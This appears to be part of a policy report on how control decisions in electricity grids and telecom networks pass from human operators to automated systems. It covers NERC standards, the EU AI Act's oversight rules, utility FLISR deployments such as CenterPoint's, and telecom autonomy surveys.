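| Switch fast-trip settings on or off | Advisory | The extra outages are worthwhile only in dry weather |
| Shut off a sound line before a windstorm | Advisory | Many customers lose power for certain to avoid a possible fire |
| Re-energise a line after a windstorm | Manual | Crews have to look for damage |
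| Isolate a router that exceeds its limits | Automatic | It could crash before staff react |
| Disconnect phones to protect other services | Automatic at AT&T | The fault could spread |
| Lock a gateway for maintenance | Manual | The work is planned in advance |

In most rows, automatic systems respond to something that has already happened, such as low frequency or a branch on a wire, while people mostly decide about events that may not happen. This is partly because people have more time to decide before a predicted event, but also because forecasts are subject to errors that don't affect current readings.

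### Testing the case for a person

The New Orleans outage supports having people set the priorities for cutting power, but it gives little support to having them pick the neighbourhoods with minutes to go, even if letting a program choose seems wrong. Entergy's staff had already made that choice most carefully in their yearly ranking, which the software tool applied. Under time pressure, operators in Jackson, Mississippi, put the ranking aside and selected the neighbourhoods themselves. Under-frequency relays also disconnect customers whom engineers selected in advance.

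People add more to these decisions when they have time to learn about individual customers. In July 2026, PG&E supplied temporary generation to Lockwood, which let a customer who uses a wheelchair and keeps large animals stay at home, an outcome that an annual ranking would not have produced. In New Orleans, some industrial customers pay less in return for agreeing to interruptions, but their contracts require notice, and they were not interrupted. The regulator Skrmetta complained about this in The Hayride's *Louisiana utility regulators to subpoena MISO officials about load shedding*, asking why these customers got discounts if nobody interrupted them.

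A shutdown is also hard to reverse, which is another reason to have a person decide. The AT&T outage began within three minutes and lasted half a day. PG&E's crews have to inspect every line before restoring power. An automatic system that shut down a city by mistake could therefore do a lot of harm before anyone corrected it.

But failing to act can be even harder to reverse. Nobody can undo a wildfire, and a cascading blackout would have taken longer to recover from than the New Orleans load shed. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare the harm of a needless shutdown carefully with the harm of failing to shut off when necessary. It favours leaving the decision to a person only if the person can make that comparison better than an automatic system, and nobody can do so within seconds. Companies can also make automatic shutdowns easier to reverse, for example by having phones reconnect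 in groups.

People may have information that the model lacks. The winds in July 2026 came from an unusual direction for fire weather, and several weather patterns that do not normally call for a shutoff coincided. A program trained on past storms might have handled this badly. PG&E's meteorologists compared their models with federal forecasts and live observations, and in May staff also had reports of fires that had already started. Even so, the meteorologists' first sign of trouble in July came from their models, too late to give emergency services the usual 48 hours' notice.

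The New Orleans case is weaker evidence for the value of human knowledge. Staff at both companies trusted the rerouting plan for three days, and MISO changed its mind because of a new model result. Entergy's phone call to ask about the plan was a sensible check on a surprising order, but it took up part of the 13 minutes between the order and the first cut. If the 500 kV line had failed during the call, the delay could have done far more harm than the check was worth.

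The last reason is that someone must answer for the decision. PG&E specifies which role makes it, and the company has to justify each shutoff in a report that a company officer verifies. It files these reports under CPUC's *Resolution ESRB-8* (2018), which restates that the regulator may review whether a shutoff was reasonable. More than 2 million people lost power in October 2019, and AP found that only a handful of the hundreds of staff in PG&E's emergency centre had basic disaster training. The regulator later faulted the state's three large utilities for not properly considering the dangers of the outages, according to Lake County News' *CPUC faults utilities for failing to protect public safety*. PG&E now has to weigh those dangers for every shutoff.

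However, a human chain of command doesn't guarantee clear responsibility. After the New Orleans load shed, MISO said it had followed its procedures, while Entergy blamed a vague order. Entergy told customers that the load shed "was not executed in a satisfactory way", then wrote in its review that it would take the same steps again with the same urgency. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025) notes that the regulator's staff, Entergy and MISO each published a separate report. At Optus, routers cut off service, but the company was still held accountable. A utility can be held responsible for a limit it sets as well as for an order it gives, provided it records who approved the limit and why.

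Fast-trip settings combine human judgment with automatic action. People look at the forecast in the morning and decide whether to turn the settings on, and relays then cut the power if they detect a fault. Utilities could handle some load shedding the same way. On a day like 25 May, an operator could arm a scheme hours ahead that would cut off a checked list of feeders only if the critical line failed. The operator would still decide whether the danger justified the risk of an outage, and would have time to warn hospitals and ask industrial customers to use less power. The scheme would have to act before the overload spread, and a false signal could black out a neighbourhood unnecessarily. Engineers would also need to have studied that particular failure in advance, which is difficult when six generators drop out within five days.

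## Rules on who may decide

A law can leave a control decision to people by giving a named role the authority to act or by requiring people to oversee AI. There is also guidance, which companies may legally ignore. Very few of these rules explicitly require a person, rather than software, to make a particular decision.

### Authority in the North American standards

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. They apply to the high-voltage grid, so they don't cover most feeders or most FLISR systems. The main standard for real-time work, *Transmission Operations*, requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". A company's "own actions" can include those of its software.

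NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so software can't issue one. Generator operators and distribution companies must obey these commands unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If a transmission operator's software detects an overload, it may open the operator's own breakers. But if a distribution company has to disconnect 50 MW of customer load, it has this duty to obey only when a person gives the order. Other rules can create a similar duty without a person, as in Texas, where power plants follow automatic dispatch targets.

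NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* words the rule for reliability coordinators in nearly the same way ("via direct actions or by issuing Operating Instructions"). The duty to obey helps explain why Entergy carried out MISO's order in New Orleans, since a disagreement between two companies' computer models is not one of the exceptions to it.

Other requirements allow automation. When a flow exceeds a limit, the transmission operator must start its plan for correcting it, and NERC accepts the settings of automatically switched equipment as evidence that it did. The half-hourly reassessment of the grid can also be automatic, because the company only has to "ensure" that it happens and can prove it with a computer log. If two companies calculate different limits for the same line, such as 200 MW and 180 MW, they have no decision to make because they must operate to the lower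 one.

The standard does explicitly reserve one decision for people, though it concerns the operators' tools rather than the grid itself. Companies must give their system operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. If the IT department wants to take contingency analysis offline for an update during a heat wave, the operator on shift can refuse.

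A separate standard, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with certified system operators. Uncertified staff may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator, who keeps "ultimate responsibility". The drafting team for an earlier version explained that no trainee should be left in control of the grid (NERC, 2010).

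The rule that lets trainees act while a certified person watches applies to "personnel", so treating software as a trainee is only an analogy. The standard doesn't specify how many positions a control room needs or how much of the work people must do themselves. A company could therefore automate almost every action and still comply, as long as certified operators filled the remaining positions. It is less clear whether the company could abolish the last position, because the standard assumes that such positions exist.

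An older type of rule named people more directly. A 2016 standard from Alberta's grid operator, AESO, *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority*, requires AESO to give its operating personnel the authority to "independently direct real time actions". This lets an operator act without asking a manager, but it does not forbid software from acting first. NERC listed its own standard with the same number among nine to retire when it proposed new operations rules. AESO's *Transmission Operations*, which takes effect in January 2028, keeps the phrase about a company's "own actions".

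### Load shedding that must be manual, and load shedding that must not

NERC's standard for emergency plans, EOP-011, comes closest to reserving a shutdown decision for people. After comments from stakeholders, the drafters added "Operator-Controlled" before "manual Load shedding" (NERC, 2014). If a plan relies on manual load shedding, an operator must therefore control the shedding.

Another NERC standard, PRC-006, requires automatic load shedding when frequency falls too far. EOP-011 requires companies to limit the overlap between the feeders used for automatic shedding and those that operators disconnect manually. Suppose relays are supposed to disconnect 200 MW, but operators have already cut off 80 MW of that load. If frequency then falls too far, the relays can remove only 120 MW and cannot provide the full reduction the grid needs.

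These standards do not prohibit other automatic schemes. A company that wants to use a remedial action scheme to disconnect customers must first submit the design to its reliability coordinator, so people review the scheme once, before it goes into service.

### What the EU counts as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that requires human oversight of AI in these networks. Its list of high-risk uses includes "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure" and in the supply of electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecom networks, data centres and cloud services. An AI system in a control room is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component.

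Article 3 of the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so there is room for dispute about whether equipment counts as a safety component when the infrastructure needs it to function and its failure would endanger people or property.

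The software must also count as AI, which under the Act means it infers how to produce its outputs. Another recital excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines also exclude some software that speeds up established methods of mathematical optimisation.

| System | AI under the Act? | Safety component? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
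| Conventional dispatch optimiser | Doubtful | Unlikely | Probably not |
| FLISR controller with fixed rules | No | Its failure could injure someone | No |
| FLISR controller with a learned model | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Telecom repair agent | Yes | Depends on what it controls | Unclear |

A dispatch optimiser mainly reduces costs. If its instructions would overload a line, engineers can correct them and relays can disconnect the line before it is damaged. The optimiser is also part of how the grid functions, which counts against it under the recital. A learned model that sets the line limits or the amount of reserve would be a stronger candidate, because those margins exist to keep the grid secure.

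The Act does not apply to a FLISR controller that runs on fixed rules, as the systems from Oracle and S&C Electric do, even though it can endanger line workers. If the manufacturer replaced those rules with a learned model, the controller would probably fall under the high-risk duties, although the danger would be the same. There is a reason to treat the two differently, because engineers can trace a fixed rule and test it more fully, but it means that the Act does not sort control systems by how much harm they can do.

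NBN Co's agent, which corrects radio interference, would be AI under this definition. Its purpose is service quality, which suggests that it isn't a safety component. But a bad change could prevent people from calling an ambulance, and Article 3 covers components whose failure endangers health. An agent that could reroute emergency calls or switch off masts would be much harder to exempt. The Act does not yet impose these duties, so courts have not had to settle such cases.

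### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

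The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of biometric identification. A learned FLISR controller could therefore run in automatic mode if dispatchers could monitor it, switch it off and reverse its actions. If it finished switching in two seconds, nobody could stop it in time, and oversight would mostly mean deciding when to enable it and correcting its mistakes. Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, so a regulator might still want tighter limits on what such a controller can do. The article also can't ensure that the person monitoring the controller exercises judgement, which is the same problem that arises when people approve actions out of habit.

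These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also generally exempts systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly. A utility that is unsure whether its controller would comply therefore has some incentive to install it before that date.

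### Guidance without legal force

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in system operations goes further than NERC's standards. It recommends that operators have the final input on actions that AI generates, which in this report's terms means advisory or approval mode. The paper is guidance, and neither NERC nor FERC, the US regulator that approves NERC's standards, appears to have made the recommendation binding since.

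In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. The US agency, CISA, had Australia's as its main partner. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends that companies "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". It cites safety and latency, the delay before a system responds.

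Latency is an odd reason to add a person, because people are usually slower than the software. It is a better reason to keep fast tasks on conventional controllers. The stronger reason to add a person is that problems with an AI that directly controls equipment can escalate before operators notice.

"Limit" also does not mean "ban". The agencies' list of established and potential uses includes small pre-trained models in local controllers, for tasks such as balancing load or maintaining a safe state. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in. They also advise companies to set a level of performance below which control returns to a non-AI system, and to log the AI's decisions under a separate identity. The separate identity would help investigators establish whether a person or a program opened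 a breaker, which is hard if both use the same account.

The document states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but a disclaimer at the end says everything in it is voluntary. It can still gain some legal weight indirectly, for example if a regulator or court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. It recommends that everyone involved learn how mature the technology is and what risks it carries. Companies don't have to follow this advice either.

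### New York's inventory

Regulators can also ask companies what they have automated. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures for using AI, as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports. The commission will then compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

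The order reserves no decisions for people, but it defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Read literally, that could include a FLISR controller with fixed rules, which the EU law leaves out. Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems, and did not mention switching. The inventories would be most useful if they also listed each system's mode, because "AI for outage restoration" could mean a map on a dispatcher's screen or a program that closes switches.

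### Emergency calls and the officer who signs

Telecom rules mostly prescribe results and paperwork. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission requires companies to notify it of serious outages, in many cases within two hours. Each company that provides key parts of the emergency-call system must also have a corporate officer responsible for network operations certify every year that the company has taken reasonable measures, such as providing backup power and separate routes. The officer is accountable for the network's design, but the company decides which circuit to switch during a fault and whether a person makes that choice.

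Australian telecom companies have to carry emergency calls and, after a major outage, check on the people whose calls failed. Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties for breaking such rules in the 2023 outage. Optus had a duty to connect the calls regardless of whether an engineer or the routers' preset limits cut them off.

### Rules, policy and liability

Utilities' use of fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) suggests that rules aren't the main reason people still make some decisions. NSTAR dropped its approval step in 2013 while CenterPoint kept one, and no federal rule accounted for the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies had different state regulators, but NSTAR made the change voluntarily.

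Liability affects such choices, though not always in favour of a human decision. A company normally has to answer for its equipment as well as its staff, so adding an approval step does not remove its responsibility. The step makes financial sense if it prevents more harm than the delay costs:

$$e\,c\,H > d$$

Here *e* is the chance that an unapproved action causes harm the company must pay for, *c* is the share of such actions a reviewer would catch, *H* is the cost of the harm and *d* is the cost of waiting. If one action in 10,000 causes $20 million of harm and reviewers catch half of these, approval is worth $1,000 per action. If better software reduces the error rate to one in 50,000, the value falls to $200. A company that loses $500 per action by waiting would keep the approval step in the first case and drop it in the second.

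A utility's liability also depends on the kind of harm. California's courts can make a utility pay for fires its lines start even if it wasn't negligent, and PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire. Customers who lose power usually have much weaker claims, because utilities' terms of service tend to limit them. This difference gives a California utility a strong reason to disable automatic reclosing in dry weather, but not, by itself, a reason to have a person rather than a relay disconnect the line.

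Fear of liability can also make an operator wait too long to cut power to a neighbourhood. The US-Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software sold from 9 December 2026 will be able to claim compensation from its maker. A supplier might therefore insist that customers keep a human approval step, even where neither the AI Act nor their own policies require one.

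The rules mostly let a company's managers choose between approval and automatic mode, so a utility can remove an approval step once it trusts the software enough. They are stricter where one company directs another, as with Operating Instructions, and they require certified staff on shift. A requirement for operator-controlled load shedding also stays in place until NERC and FERC change it.

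## How fast decisions are passing from people to software

A utility can install hundreds of automatic switches without giving software a single decision, because dispatchers may still have to approve every switching plan. Four measures help to show what has changed:

- **Coverage** is the share of feeders, or of telecom scenarios, that a company has automated. It shows where the equipment is, but not whether people still approve what it does.
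- **Mode** is the share of that automation that acts without approval. It misses the cases that the software hands back, which may be the ones that matter most.
- **Departures** are the times when people refuse, change or bypass the software's choice. Great Britain's skip rate comes closest to a public measure of this, although the optimiser causes many skips itself. A fall in departures can mean that the software has improved or that people have stopped checking it.
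- **Reversals** are cases where a company withdraws automation or adds a sign-off after an incident. Companies publicise new equipment more readily than they publicise its withdrawal, so a public count will probably be too low.

Coverage and mode have to be combined to estimate how many decisions software really makes. For faults on power lines, the share that software handles alone is

$$A = c\,m\,(1-h)$$

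where *c* is the share of faults that occur on automated feeders, *m* is the share of those faults where the system is in automatic mode, and *h* is the share of those that it hands back. If 20% of faults occur on automated feeders, 80% of those find the system in automatic mode and it hands back a quarter, software handles 12% of all faults alone. Removing the remaining approval steps would raise this to 15%, while doubling coverage would raise it to 24%. When few feeders have the equipment, installing more of it can therefore matter more than changing who approves the plans.

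### CenterPoint since 2014

CenterPoint Energy, which supplies the Houston area, was the only one of five utilities in the U.S. Department of Energy's 2014 study that still required manual validation at the end of the project. It had upgraded about 180 of its 1,500 feeders and installed more than 560 automated switches. It planned to remove the validation step, starting with tests on a few substations and feeders.

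Years later, some of CenterPoint's switching schemes were apparently still not fully automated. Guidehouse's *Independent Analysis and Review of CenterPoint Energy Houston Electric, LLC's Resiliency Plan* advised the company to analyse the benefits of "transitioning to fully automated" schemes for new switches and possibly for existing ones.

Hurricane Beryl cut off power to 2.1 million CenterPoint customers in July 2024. PA Consulting's *CenterPoint Beryl After Action Final Report* found that nearly 78% of overhead feeders had locked out and that clearing the lockouts took about three days. Most circuits had one remote-controlled switch at the midpoint and another at a tie to a neighbouring circuit, but crews still isolated faults mainly with hand-operated switches in the field.

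More automation would have helped less than usual in such a storm, because a tie switch can't restore power if the neighbouring feeder is also out. But PA Consulting also found that, whatever the weather, the distribution controllers responsible for the feeders had to call operators in another group to open or close a feeder's substation breaker. It recommended giving the controllers authority over those breakers. Automatic restoration would face the same division of authority, since it has to close the substation breaker to supply customers upstream of a fault.

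CenterPoint began a resilience programme in August 2024 and had installed more than 650 self-healing devices under it by mid-2026, according to T&D World's *CenterPoint Energy Reports Progress on Greater Houston Grid Resiliency Initiative* (2026). The company already had devices of this kind. Greentech Media's *How CenterPoint's Integrated Smart Grid Is Paying Off* counted some 750 installed under an earlier federal grant. The Katy News gave a much higher total for the new programme, more than 5,150 automated devices, but that figure probably includes the small reclosers that protect side branches, which cannot reroute power.

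None of these counts shows whether a dispatcher still has to validate a restoration plan. CenterPoint Energy's *2026-2028 Systemwide Resiliency Plan* (2025) sets a target for all the lines that serve the most customers to have devices "capable of self-healing", which describes the equipment but not whether it operates without a dispatcher's approval. In *Direct Testimony of Deryl Tumlinson*, Tumlinson told the Texas regulator on the company's behalf that the switches "may be operated automatically or remotely". The mode could also differ between isolation and restoration, since a switch might open by itself to cut out the damaged section but a dispatcher might still have to close the tie. CenterPoint has clearly extended its coverage since 2014, but it is not known whether it has changed the mode.

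It is also unclear how much customers have gained. Tumlinson credits the company's earlier automation with saving 665 million customer-minutes of outage during the 2024 storms, or nearly four hours per customer. In *Direct Testimony of Michael E. Ivey* (2025), Ivey, an engineer hired by a coalition of Houston-area cities, opposed spending $107.3 million on 900 more switches. He pointed out that the average time without power and the average number of interruptions had both trended upwards between 2015 and 2024 and had passed the company's maximum targets.

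Neither figure is conclusive. The 665 million minutes depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the devices. Ivey's trends cover the whole network and may have worsened for other reasons. For example, PA Consulting reports that years of freezes and droughts had weakened Houston's trees. Comparing similar feeders with and without the switches would be more informative than either figure.

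### Coverage at other utilities

The 2014 study allows a rough comparison of coverage and mode. DTE, a Michigan utility, provides a more recent case.

| Utility | Automated feeders | Share | Mode |
|---|---|---:|---|
| CenterPoint, 2014 | About 180 of 1,500 | 12% | Approval |
| NSTAR, 2014 | About 400 of 1,950 | 21% | Automatic since 2013 |
| Pepco Holdings, 2014 | 113 | 6% | Automatic |
| Southern Company, 2014 | About 750 of 4,700 | 16% | Automatic |
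| DTE, 2026 | Programme for all 3,300 | 100% planned | Still validating |

The NSTAR and CenterPoint rows count feeders with automation equipment, some of which may not have had full FLISR. Even so, four of the five companies in the 2014 study had already moved to automatic mode while most of their feeders had no automation equipment. On those feeders, people still made the decisions because nobody had automated the lines, not because a rule or policy reserved the decisions for them.

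A share of feeders can also be misleading. Alabama Power had self-healing networks on 440 feeders with about 198,000 customers, while Georgia Power, another Southern Company subsidiary, had them on just over 250 feeders but with more than 360,000 customers.

Pepco Holdings automated its worst-performing feeders first, so the 6% it automated probably had more than 6% of the faults. Suppose a network has 100 feeders, and the six worst have three faults a year each while the others have one. Automating those six would cover 18 of 112 faults, or 16%. Each later feeder would add fewer faults, so the number of automated decisions would grow more slowly than the number of devices.

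DTE began a five-year programme in 2023 to bring FLISR to every feeder. According to DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, the company is testing the software against real faults in stages. It first checked the accuracy of manual fault location, then moved to automatic location, and then to isolation and restoration in advisory mode. DTE could therefore reach full coverage while its operators still do all the switching. If it later changed the mode for the whole network at once, thousands of decisions a year could pass to software without any new equipment.

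### What the telecom surveys measure

In TM Forum's survey of March 2026, 21% of respondents said their companies operated at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% the year before. Fierce Network reports that 125 people in 80 companies answered. In a sample that size, 21% is about 26 people and 19% is about 24, so two or three answers account for the increase.

If both years' surveys were random samples of 125, the 95% margin of error for the change would be

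$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{125} + \frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{125}} \approx \pm 0.10$$

or about ten percentage points either way. The true change could be a rise of 12 points or a fall of eight. If colleagues at the same company tend to give the same answer, the effective sample is closer to 80 and the margin grows to about 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point change, TM Forum would need roughly 6,300 respondents in each year, which is hardly practical in an industry with so few large operators. Asking the same companies every year would work better, because differences between companies would no longer obscure the change.

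Other surveys give very different figures. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 study produced with TM Forum, found that 6% of telecom executives put their company at Level 4 and 22% expected it to be there in three years. In the same year, Bain & Company found that 20% of operators reported Level 4 or 5. An Accenture study cited by Fierce Network found that 79% of operators were at Level 0 or 1 and only 22% expected to reach Level 4 by 2030. Yet Telecoms Tech News reports that 81% of operators aim for Level 4 or above by 2030. It also reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026.

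| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 21% at Level 3 or above | People's ratings of their company overall |
| 6% at Level 4 | Executives' ratings of their company |
| 20% at Level 4 or 5 | Operators with that level in selected domains |
| 79% at Level 0 or 1 | Operators in Accenture's study |
| 40 validations | Individual scenarios that passed an assessment |
| 22% expected at Level 4 by 2028 | Executives' forecasts |
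| 81% aiming for Level 4 by 2030 | Operators' targets |

The sources' figures differ mostly because they count different things. An operator that has automated its handling of radio faults and little else belongs in Bain's 20% but not in IBM's 6%. The validations average just over two per operator. China Mobile has more than 100 scenarios, so two validations would cover about 2% of the scenarios at an operator with that many.

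The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 200 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Singapore and Australia, but none in China, whose operators are among the leaders in automation. The 6% represents about 12 people, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 3% to 9%.

IBM's survey implies that 28% of companies were at Level 3 or above, compared with TM Forum's 21%, a gap that chance could explain. Accenture's result is harder to reconcile with the others. About four in ten of IBM's respondents chose Level 0 or 1, roughly half of Accenture's share, which suggests that the two studies applied the levels differently or covered very different companies.

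The targets are weak evidence about the pace. Going from 6% to 22% at Level 4 in three years would require a gain of more than five points a year. TM Forum's survey recorded a two-point gain at a lower level, and that may be noise. The 81% would be easier to achieve if operators counted automating one or two scenarios as success.

The number of validations cannot yet show a trend either. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum presented 37 certificates in November 2025 for progress towards Level 4. If that figure and the 40 reported seven months later are running totals of the same thing, TM Forum added only three in that time. If each is a separate batch, the total is at least 77.

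Counting automatic actions would overstate how many decisions have passed from people to software. T-Mobile's technology chief told an industry conference that its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a US winter storm in January 2026. Staff would never have made that many by hand in a few days, so most of them were new decisions that only software could make.

### Automation that companies switch off again

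In the clearest withdrawal of automation so far, PG&E temporarily disables FLISR, which automatically isolates faults and restores service, on circuits where it has turned on fast-trip settings. These settings make disconnecting a line more automatic, but without FLISR, restoring it is less automatic.

Other companies have responded to serious failures by changing or adding automation rather than reducing it. Optus kept its routers' automatic limits after the 2023 outage but changed the conditions that trigger them. After Beryl, PA Consulting recommended more remote-controlled switches, with no more than 500 customers on each section of line.

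A utility can reverse a change of mode without touching any equipment. Oracle's software has a manual setting and a "restore only" setting, in which FLISR does not act on a feeder's own faults but can still use that feeder to help restore its neighbours. An operations manager could switch a hundred feeders from automatic to manual without changing the number of self-healing devices in the utility's annual report. The lack of a well-known reversal is therefore weak evidence that reversals are rare. Regulators could get better evidence by asking utilities for the dates and reasons of all mode changes.

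### Why adoption is slower than AI development

AI companies release more capable models every few months, but CenterPoint was still using mostly hand-operated switches to isolate faults ten years after the federal study. A better model would have made little difference, because ordinary FLISR runs on fixed rules. CenterPoint still needed remote-controlled switches, radio links and authority for the software to operate breakers.

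CenterPoint's proposed 900 switches would cost about $119,000 each and take three years to install. PA Consulting recommends dividing the company's 2.8 million customers into sections of 500, which would require at least 5,600 sections. If each new switch created one section, the 900 would provide about a sixth of them.

The equipment also needs maintenance. The utilities in the 2014 study reported that batteries often failed and that firmware needed frequent updates and retesting. NSTAR found gaps in its radio coverage after it began installing the switches. Each feeder also has its own complications. National Grid's topics for a talk at DISTRIBUTECH (2026) include coordination with other automatic schemes, solar panels that hide the true load, and interlocks that protect maintenance workers.

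**Testing.** Michael Hanson of the US operator Verizon told IBM that people stay involved in decisions whose results are not yet predictable. Once the data show that an action consistently works, Verizon lets software carry it out and monitors the results. How long this takes depends on how often the situation arises. If a system succeeds in *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate *p* is, with 95% confidence, below the value that solves

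$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or approximately} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

The five utilities in the 2014 study recorded 266 FLISR operations in a year. Even if all of them had been flawless, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flawless operations, or 11 years at the same pace. NESO takes more than 200,000 balancing actions a month, so it could collect 3,000 trials of a routine instruction within a day. By this reasoning, decisions made thousands of times a day should pass to software sooner than those made in a few storms a year, even if the software is equally good at both.

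Simulation can speed this up. Georgia Power built a simulator that removed the need for field trials, and also used it to train operators. But a simulated test only covers the faults that engineers thought to include. EPRI is developing standard test cases for FLISR so that utilities can find a system's weak points before installing it, according to T&D World. Without a standard, each company has to gather its own evidence, as DTE is doing.

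A utility that lets software act must be able to explain afterwards what the software did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use of AI. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is a bigger obstacle for learned models than for fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) systems that follow fixed rules. A more capable model would not remove the obstacle unless the utility also kept better records.

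Regulators influence the pace of automation even when they have no rule about who makes decisions. In Texas, Ivey asked the commission to remove the 900 switches from CenterPoint's plan until a study had explained why earlier ones had not improved reliability. Refusing to fund the switches would slow automation as effectively as requiring human approval. In telecoms, IBM found that many domains stop at Level 3 because data gaps or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return from Level 4. Roberto Kung of the French operator Orange said "it doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere", so a network that stays at Level 3 is not necessarily behind schedule.

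Staff and managers can also slow the transfer of decisions to software. Industry leaders at a 2025 conference told Bain & Company that cultural resistance was the main obstacle to autonomous networks. Some of that resistance may be reasonable caution, since many of the same companies lack good data. In IBM's survey, only 19% of operators had built AI into three or more network functions.

Better AI could still speed up parts of this work, such as writing test cases or cleaning up network data. It would have the most effect where the equipment is already installed and people only approve its actions. A telecom operator can update its software nationwide in one night, while a utility has to send a crew to each pole.

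### What outage records leave out

The number of large outages on record depends on how often disturbances begin to spread and how often operators stop them. Suppose 100 disturbances begin to spread on a grid over ten years and operators stop 90, leaving ten large outages on record. If automation replaced the operators and stopped only 80, large outages would double to 20, even with the same lines, weather and number of disturbances. If it stopped 95, they would fall to five.

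The outage records include the ten disturbances that became outages but omit the other 90, which would show what the operators contribute. An engineer who looks only at the ten might conclude that the grid rarely gets into serious trouble and that the operators have little to do. Engineers therefore cannot tell from these records in advance whether the software that replaces the operators will do better or worse.

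It also takes a long time after the change to tell from outage counts that the automation is weaker. In this example, the grid averaged one large outage a year before the change and would average two with the weaker automation. After three years, the company would expect six outages instead of three, but even with no change, chance would produce six or more in about 8% of three-year periods. To find out sooner, control rooms would have to log the disturbances operators stop and how they stop them, starting well before software takes over the work.
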